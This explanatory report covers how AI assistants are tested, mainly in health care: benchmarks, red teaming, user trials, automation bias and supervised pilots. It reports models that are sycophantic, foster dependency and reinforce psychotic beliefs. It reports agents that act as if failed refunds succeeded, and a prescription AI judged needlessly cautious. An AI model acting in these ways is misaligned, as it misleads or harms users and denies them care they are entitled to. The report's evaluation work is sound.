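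A prompt telling the model to act therapeutically raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. More reasoning raised it in 9 of 30 and lowered it in 21. Neither reliably made models safer. A high score also does not show that a model completed every safety step, because some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before any safety planning, and the scoring did not penalise models for steps they never reached.

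### Succeeding every time

Business assistants often take actions as well as talk. In tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and others, a simulated customer might ask to change a flight or return an order. The assistant can look up and edit records but must follow the company's policy. It passes if it leaves the database exactly right and gives the customer the necessary information.

An assistant that passes once may fail the next time. The measure pass^k is the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed. If each run has a 90% chance of success:

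- two runs: 0.9² = 81%
- four runs: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%
- eight runs: 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that an assistant always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Its average is still 90%, and so is its pass^8. This second assistant is much easier to make safe, because the company can identify the tasks it fails and send them to staff.

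Later versions of tau-bench have added telecoms, banking and voice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark built at Microsoft, with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support, each run 20 times. The last column below gives all-run success divided by single-run success, a measure of consistency from *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tau-bench to Southeast Asian languages.

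| Model | Single run | All 20 runs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on nearly half of the tasks and about 36% of runs on the rest. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of them. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but a company can't rely on repeated attempts for actions such as issuing a refund.

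On average across models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error or failed lookup that the assistant did not recover from. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked, and a customer might then wait for a refund that nobody had issued. In other failures, the assistant changed the wrong record. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. Separate reporting seems wise because a composite score could hide a few prohibited transactions behind many successful ones.

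### What red teaming finds

Red teamers try to make a system fail. They may claim authority they don't have, build a request on an invented fact, keep pushing over a long chat, or plant instructions in a document that the assistant will read. Red teamers who adapt to each reply can find faults that no one thought to test for in a benchmark.

In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained red teamers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them. It was sycophantic in 15, fostered emotional dependency in 10 and reinforced psychotic beliefs in 10. This is good evidence that the model has these faults, but it doesn't mean that 90% of long conversations go wrong, because the red teamers were trying to make the model fail. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often users behave like the red teamers, which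 red teaming cannot measure. Red teaming that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the conversations are not a random sample of real use, and the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

Testers can measure how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and others in which researchers put an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease into the prompt. Models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the countermeasure. Developers can use such a rate to compare two versions of a product, but it doesn't measure how often the product harms people in use. After a red team finds a fault, the developer should add it to the hazard log and test many variations of the conversation, since a fix may work only for the exact wording that exposed the fault.

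### Does the simulator resemble real users?

Sivanathan and colleagues propose three tests of a simulator: whether its conversations look real, whether its mix of cases matches reality, and whether its results predict what happens with real patients.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns whether simulated users seem real. In *VitaBench* (2025), two annotators gave simulated users an average of 9.48 out of 10, but mainly for keeping to their instructions and profiles. Vowels and colleagues compared the wording of their simulated patients with 50 real conversations between people and a mental health chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the studies those conversations came from had excluded people at risk, so there is no such evidence for the 160 of 200 K-Bench cases in which risk was present. A stricter check would be to ask clinicians to tell real transcripts from simulated ones.

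These tests usually use a deliberately unrepresentative mix of cases. Auger and Scott represented rare and common headaches equally so that they could study the rare ones. To reweight such results to reflect actual use, as with the oversampled emergencies discussed earlier, testers would also need to know how often patients leave out the decisive fact. Health benchmarks contain few crisis questions, and most of those are not in conversations. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries mentioning suicidal thoughts, only nine of them in conversational benchmarks.

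The evidence is least encouraging on whether simulated conversations predict what happens with real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated customers on 165 tau-bench tasks and found that they behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used tau-bench, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for people. In the medical experiment by Bean and others, simulated users failed to predict how real users fared. One likely reason is that simulated users are too easy to deal with. Those in Li and colleagues' benchmark cooperate and never change their goal, while a real customer may be angry or ask for something else halfway through.

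Sivanathan and colleagues treat a good simulator score as a requirement for further testing, not as grounds for release. A bad score is easier to act on, because an assistant that fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about diabetes will probably not ask a real patient either.

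## Experiments with people who use the tools

To learn whether a tool helps people decide, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. In some experiments, they also plant errors in the advice and count how many people notice them.

### The public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 for the experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could cause the symptoms in each scenario. Each participant played the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they based that choice on.

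The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

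| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participants | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

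On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and participants wrote one down about half as often as the models mentioned one. Performance therefore dropped both before and after the model gave its advice.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

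The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

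The team then repeated the experiment with an LLM playing each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the wrong care, and did not predict those in which real people would miss the condition. Scores on matching exam questions were no better at predicting either.

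The participants were not ill, and a person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. A bigger problem is that all three models are several generations behind those in use in December 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that users will automatically benefit. A newer model may well reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but it would reduce the second only if it also made the important suggestion hard to miss.

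A larger trial in China used somewhat newer models. According to Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, the researchers planned to enrol 6,360 adults, who would judge a written case, consult either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine, and then judge the case again. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration includes no results. The design could favour DeepSeek, because the researchers exclude anyone who finishes in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine, which may remove more of the hasty participants from the DeepSeek group.

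### When the software asks the questions

Missing information should be the easier problem to fix, because the software can ask for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. Google offered a research chatbot in its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 US users completed at least one conversation. The study randomly assigned each user one of five versions. In the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no instructions and the user led the conversation. Two versions worked through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

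The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The versions with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, so having the software ask questions seems to matter more than exactly which questions it asks.

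Most participants never reported a provider's diagnosis; 1,228 did, and doctors assessed 517 of those cases. Doctors who read the same transcripts produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, though they could not ask questions of their own. The study scored the chatbot's list, not what the user decided to do, so it addresses only the first of the two losses that Bean and colleagues found and does not show whether users overlooked the right item on the list.

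Even so, the finding is useful because the change is easy to make. Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. This may reassure developers who worry that questions annoy people.

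Google also tried a structured conversation for a less risky purpose, preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimally instructed chatbot with one that asked about the visit, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash between November 2025 and May 2026. After the structured conversation, 73.8% of respondents felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the ordinary one. Doctors who didn't know about the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones. They rated safety as high in both groups.

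Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show that using one is better than writing a list on paper. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed only the 802 who later had an eligible health conversation, and they had survey answers for just 79 conversations with the ordinary chatbot. They also excluded pregnant people and those with known mental health disorders.

Patients' ratings and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. In a much smaller comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. A supplier therefore cannot use satisfaction surveys as evidence that its advice is safe.

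### Doctors with good advice and with bad

Trials of LLMs with doctors have had mixed results, even though doctors know which symptoms matter. In a 2024 trial by Goh and others, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-5.4 in their NOHARM experiment.

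People with less experience tend to gain more. Among 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

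All of this depends on the advice being mostly right. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that the doctors could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The two groups chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

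These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done without AI. The KAUST talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) calls the comparison group "unassisted", which makes the harm from using the tool sound better established than it is.

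All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The course did not make them immune. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group. An earlier Pakistani trial of 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all of its participants first. KAUST credits a training programme with a gain of 27.5 points, apparently in that trial, but because every participant was trained, the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the LLM.

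*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older imaging experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and others had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The readers who stand to gain most from a good tool may therefore also be the most likely to be misled by a bad one.

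Other experiments found far less harm. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), this happened in 12 of 5,264, or 0.2%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they count every assessment, including those where the advice was right. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong only 120 times, and harmful adoption occurred in about one in ten of those cases. In the other study, the experts changed sides to match the AI only 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse, so following the advice did more harm than good despite the 7% rate. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have also counted how often clinicians adopt harmful advice when treating real patients.

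### When a person is the safeguard

Suppliers often argue that a tool is safe because a person checks its output. For that to work, the person has to catch wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the data needed to check both. They built CORA, a RAG tool for skin conditions, and ran it on the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They gave their own answer first, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change theirs.

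The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the same questions.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 answers) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 answers) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors using CORA corrected 31 of its 92 errors but got 67 questions wrong that CORA had got right. They did better than doctors working alone but worse than CORA alone.

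In general, suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the reviewer spoils a share *s* of the right answers. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

In the CORA study, the tool got 12.5% of answers wrong (*e*). Reviewers corrected about 34% of those errors (*c*) but made about 10% of the right answers wrong (*s*), so review removed errors from 4% of all answers and added them to 9%. The condition for review to reduce total errors becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers make only 1% of its right answers wrong, they have to correct more than 99% of its errors to reduce the total.

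The formula gives all errors the same weight, but some are often more harmful than others. If a nurse can raise the urgency of a symptom assistant's advice but not lower it, raising it unnecessarily wastes an appointment, while raising it when the advice was not urgent enough could save a life. Restricting what reviewers may change can therefore be more useful than urging them to be careful.

People are also better at rejecting wrong answers when they can check them against something. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers had convincing sources, so those with convincing sources may have come from harder questions. But the result is consistent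 with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

Business tools differ in how easily users can check their output. A loan officer can check an extracted income figure in seconds if the software shows the payslip next to it. A recruiter with a ranked list of 300 applicants can't check the ranking without reading most of the applications, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The same instruction to "review the output" therefore requires far more work from the recruiter. Time also matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure increased the size of pathologists' errors when they followed wrong advice, but not how often they followed it.

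Outside medicine, experiments on human review face an extra difficulty because the reviewer's decision can determine which outcomes are observed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes an experiment by Imai and others that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding which defendants to release before trial. If the judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release. Lenders have the same problem because they don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid.

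A company can avoid the problem by planting errors, as the medical researchers did. For example, a lender could take 200 old applications, alter the extracted income in ten of them and put all 200 through its normal review. It would then count how many of the ten the staff corrected and how many of the other 190 they changed wrongly, which gives *c* and *s*. An employer could take a few strong applicants from old vacancies, move them to the bottom of the ranking and see whether recruiters find them. Neither test affects a real applicant, provided the staff don't know which applications are old.

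### Explanations, warnings and second opinions

An explanation should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

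Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time in the group shown step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time in the group shown only the diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so part of the step-by-step group's advantage may come from better advice. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, although that removed many of the informative cases.

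The list of five did worst on this measure. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 80.0% of the cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This is surprising because doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early.

In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and others, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With visual explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. CORA's sources are also a kind of explanation, and they made doctors more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Explanations seem to make advice persuasive more reliably than they help people notice errors.

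Warnings mostly change attitudes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of LLMs. The cards moderately lowered trust in LLMs for health information, and lowered it more when they dealt specifically with health. Overall, they did not make participants more confident about when to rely on an LLM, although those who knew more about AI gained confidence and those who dislike analytical thinking lost some. The researchers didn't test whether anyone became better at rejecting bad advice, and people who trust all advice a little less may also reject good advice.

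Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice seems sensible, because it gives them something to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues review earlier research which found that such measures can reduce over-reliance, though the effect varies between tasks and users. Answering first is clearly not enough by itself, since the doctors in the CORA study all did so and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

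A warning about a particular answer is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 doctors trained to use AI. The set-up resembled the 2025 trial, with six cases and errors planted in the advice for three, but the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy score averaged from the ratings of three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

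This experiment is probably the best evidence so far that a display can help doctors deal with bad advice, but it may overstate the benefit a hospital would see. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other LLMs may rate it as plausible and show a green light, so a hospital should test the display on errors the model really made.

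### Why one afternoon is not enough

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while a hospital may use a tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's use of a tool changes as they get used to it. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the tool. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user. These two add up to the total effect of having the tool. The skilling effect compares people who lose the tool after long use with people who never had it.

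Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly without a tool and 90% on their first day with it, an immediate effect of +10 percentage points. After six months they check its answers less carefully and their accuracy with it falls to 84%, so the habituation effect is −6 points and the total effect is +4. If the tool then breaks down, they diagnose only 75% correctly, so the skilling effect is −5 points. An experiment lasting one afternoon would measure only the immediate effect.

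Longer trials can also mislead. A common design randomises each patient, so the same doctor sees the tool's advice for some patients and not for others. If using the tool had weakened the doctors' unaided skills, as in this example, the trial would compare 84% with 75%. The measured benefit would be 9 points, more than twice the true one, because the comparison would count the doctors' lost skill as a benefit of the tool.

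Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the doctors instead. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can measure loss of skill directly in those who stop. This design gives less precise estimates for the same number of doctors, so it needs a larger trial. It also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout, which the supplier of an LLM product may not be willing to promise.

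Experience with a tool can make people more or less alert to its errors. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people sceptical of its later advice, and others in which staff learned to ignore frequent alerts. The high error rates in experiments may therefore make people more alert than they would be at work. In the Pakistani trials, the doctors who got flawed advice got it in half of their cases. A doctor who notices an error in the second case will probably read the next four carefully.

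Loss of skill would also weaken human review, since a doctor must be able to diagnose a case to notice that the tool has got it wrong. A hospital could check for lost skill by having staff work through test cases without the tool every few months, and comparing their results with those of staff at a similar hospital that hasn't introduced the tool yet.

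## Silent trials, supervised pilots and staged release

After experiments with invented patients, where bad advice can't hurt anyone, a developer can expose people to the system gradually before a full launch. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its output affects nobody. In a supervised pilot, a small number of people use it while a professional checks every conversation or decision. In a staged release, the developer makes it available to a small share of ordinary users and then to more, usually with nobody checking individual answers.

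### Silent trials

To test a triage tool silently, a hospital connects it to real patient records and stores its recommendations where staff can't see them. Researchers later compare the recommendations with what the doctors decided and what happened to the patients. This tests the tool on the real mix of cases, including those with late test results or outdated medication lists. Researchers can also count how many alerts a day the staff would get.

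Patient outcomes can mislead researchers about the tool's accuracy. Suppose the tool marks 40 patients as likely to deteriorate, and all 40 are in danger. Doctors recognise 30 of them without the tool's help and treat them in time, while the other ten deteriorate. If researchers looked only at outcomes, they would count 30 false alarms, although the tool was right about all 40 patients. Researchers therefore also need to check what treatment each patient received.

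The main limitation of a silent trial is that nobody reacts to the output, so it can't show whether doctors would follow good advice, reject bad advice or stop checking. Silent trials suit chat assistants even less well, because an assistant's questions affect what the user says next. A silent assistant can only draft replies in a conversation that someone else is leading.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 2026 telemedicine study by Saenz and others of 1,094 encounters, which resembled a silent trial because the clinicians were blind to the AI's diagnoses. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases when its confidence was above a preset threshold, and in 87.0% when it was below. A service could use such a threshold to send uncertain cases to a clinician. The filter removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the truth, but almost one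 in five of these worst errors had high confidence and would have passed.

The study also left out the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that it included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so neither percentage applies to someone with three vague complaints.

### The Nigerian study

One way around the blind spot is to let staff react to the advice without letting their reactions affect the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this for 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

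Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. The health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from an LLM, and revised the plan. The patient then saw a doctor, who examined them from scratch and provided all the treatment. Afterwards the doctor rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, and had academic doctors review the written notes for 59 patients.

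The health workers liked the advice. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans and the diagnoses in 41%, and said after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The doctors' ratings were much less favourable:

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error, before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who saw the patients, 450 patients | 64% | 63% |
| The same doctors, 59 selected patients | 93% | 90% |
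| Academic reviewers, the same 59 patients | 63% | 48% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The first row covers fewer than 660 patients mainly because the researchers left out ratings affected by a software fault, which always showed doctors the unassisted plan first until late February.

The doctors who had seen the patients did notice small improvements. For instance, the share of plans that lacked a necessary drug fell from 38.3% to 35.8%. But the revised plans also contained slightly more tests that were useless.

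The laboratory results were mixed. The next table shows how often the health workers ordered a test in their plans before and after the LLM's advice, with the doctors' orders for comparison.

| Condition | Ordered for patients who had it (before → after; doctors) | Ordered for patients who did not (before → after; doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 13 → 12 of 15; 9 | 300 → 278; 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 2 → 3 of 15; 3 | 25 → 38; 11 |
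| Anaemia | 4 → 5 of 49; 4 | 37 → 60; 16 |

The LLM reduced unnecessary malaria tests, but for the other two conditions it added many tests and found one more case of each. The lost malaria case was a human mistake. The LLM's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

### Why the measures disagreed

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients for their especially bad plans or large changes in the doctor's rating, so the sample was not typical. This selection can't explain the disagreement, because the doctors in the clinic rated the same 59 patients and saw no significant improvement.

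A manual review suggested that the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often prompted the health worker to deal with it, even though its instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority. The academic reviewers thought this would do patients a lot of good. The doctors in the clinic may have thought that it would not help with the problem that had brought the patient in, or that the patient would not keep up the treatment. It is hard to say who was right, because the reviewers had more training but had never met the patients. The laboratory tests could not settle the matter because none measured blood pressure.

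A reviewer who sees only the notes also can't know what the health worker failed to ask or write down. The same gaps limit an LLM's advice. When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

The clinic doctors were also an imperfect standard. They ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia, and they judged the health workers' plans partly by comparing them with their own plans. Their agreement with the academic reviewers on whether a plan risked short-term harm was barely better than chance.

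The health workers did little to filter out bad advice. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, according to the researchers, who used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions. Unlike staff in a later Kenyan trial where the advice did reach patients, these workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have taken less care than usual. Even so, a clinic that relied on staff opinion and a review of notes, the two cheapest measures, would have concluded that the tool worked well.

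### A doctor watching every conversation

The next step is to let patients talk to the system directly. Brodeur and colleagues did this with AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent appointment, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and it suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A second doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen.

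This supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, the conversation seriously distressed the patient, the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read every transcript. No chat met any of the four criteria, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

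Supervisors spoke up in three of the 100 conversations. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. With a sample this small, the true share of conversations that need a doctor's help could be as high as about 8%. These remarks did not count as failures under the study's rules, but the clarification about emergency care suggests that AMIE's safety advice was incomplete, and an unsupervised patient would not have got the correction about the operation.

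Reviewers checked the patients' records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first suggestion matched in 55. Other doctors, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its treatment plans about as safe as those of the clinic's staff but less practical and less cost-effective. The staff had the advantage of examining the patient and reading AMIE's chat.

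The patients were a favourable group. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and required patients to have a single main complaint, speak English as their main language, and use a computer rather than a phone. Two people whom these rules should have excluded got through because the reason they gave for the appointment was not what they wanted to talk about. Any product that relies on users to exclude themselves will have the same problem. No patient in the study needed to go to hospital at once, so it can't show whether AMIE would send someone who did.

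Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the change in effect split the study into two pilots of about 50 patients each. Even if none of the 50 chats in a pilot had to be stopped, the true rate of stops could be as high as 6% (95% confidence).

### Prescription renewals in Utah

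AMIE was supervised as part of a study, whereas the plan in Utah is to start with supervision and later remove most of it. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system can't prescribe anything new or renew controlled drugs. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

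In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor approves every renewal. In the second, the company checks a 10% sample, and in the third it checks cases at random. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, which were still the latest detailed figures seven months into the programme. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

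The 97% agreement rate is generous. A second doctor could overturn the first doctor's objection, but nobody checked the renewals the first doctor had approved, so the extra review could only raise the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so, like the academic reviewers in Kano, they could not see what the patient had left out.

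The American College of Physicians makes a similar objection, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. This seems right, because if a patient has started to have dizzy spells on a blood pressure drug and the AI doesn't ask about them, both the AI and the doctor will approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

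At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would accept. In the second phase, with a random check of 10%, about 20 of those 22 would go through unreviewed. Most might be harmless, since the state reports that the risks were generally mild in the disagreements it analysed. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the plan was for doctors to review the first 250 patients. If that is the total, it averages little more than one patient per drug.

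The doctors considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may be reasonable, because needless caution delays people's medicine. But a less cautious version will make different mistakes, so the old version's agreement rate doesn't apply to it.

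Deseret News (2026) reported that, before the launch, the company gave the state a comparison with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases. This was weak evidence for the use the state was about to allow, because diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable.

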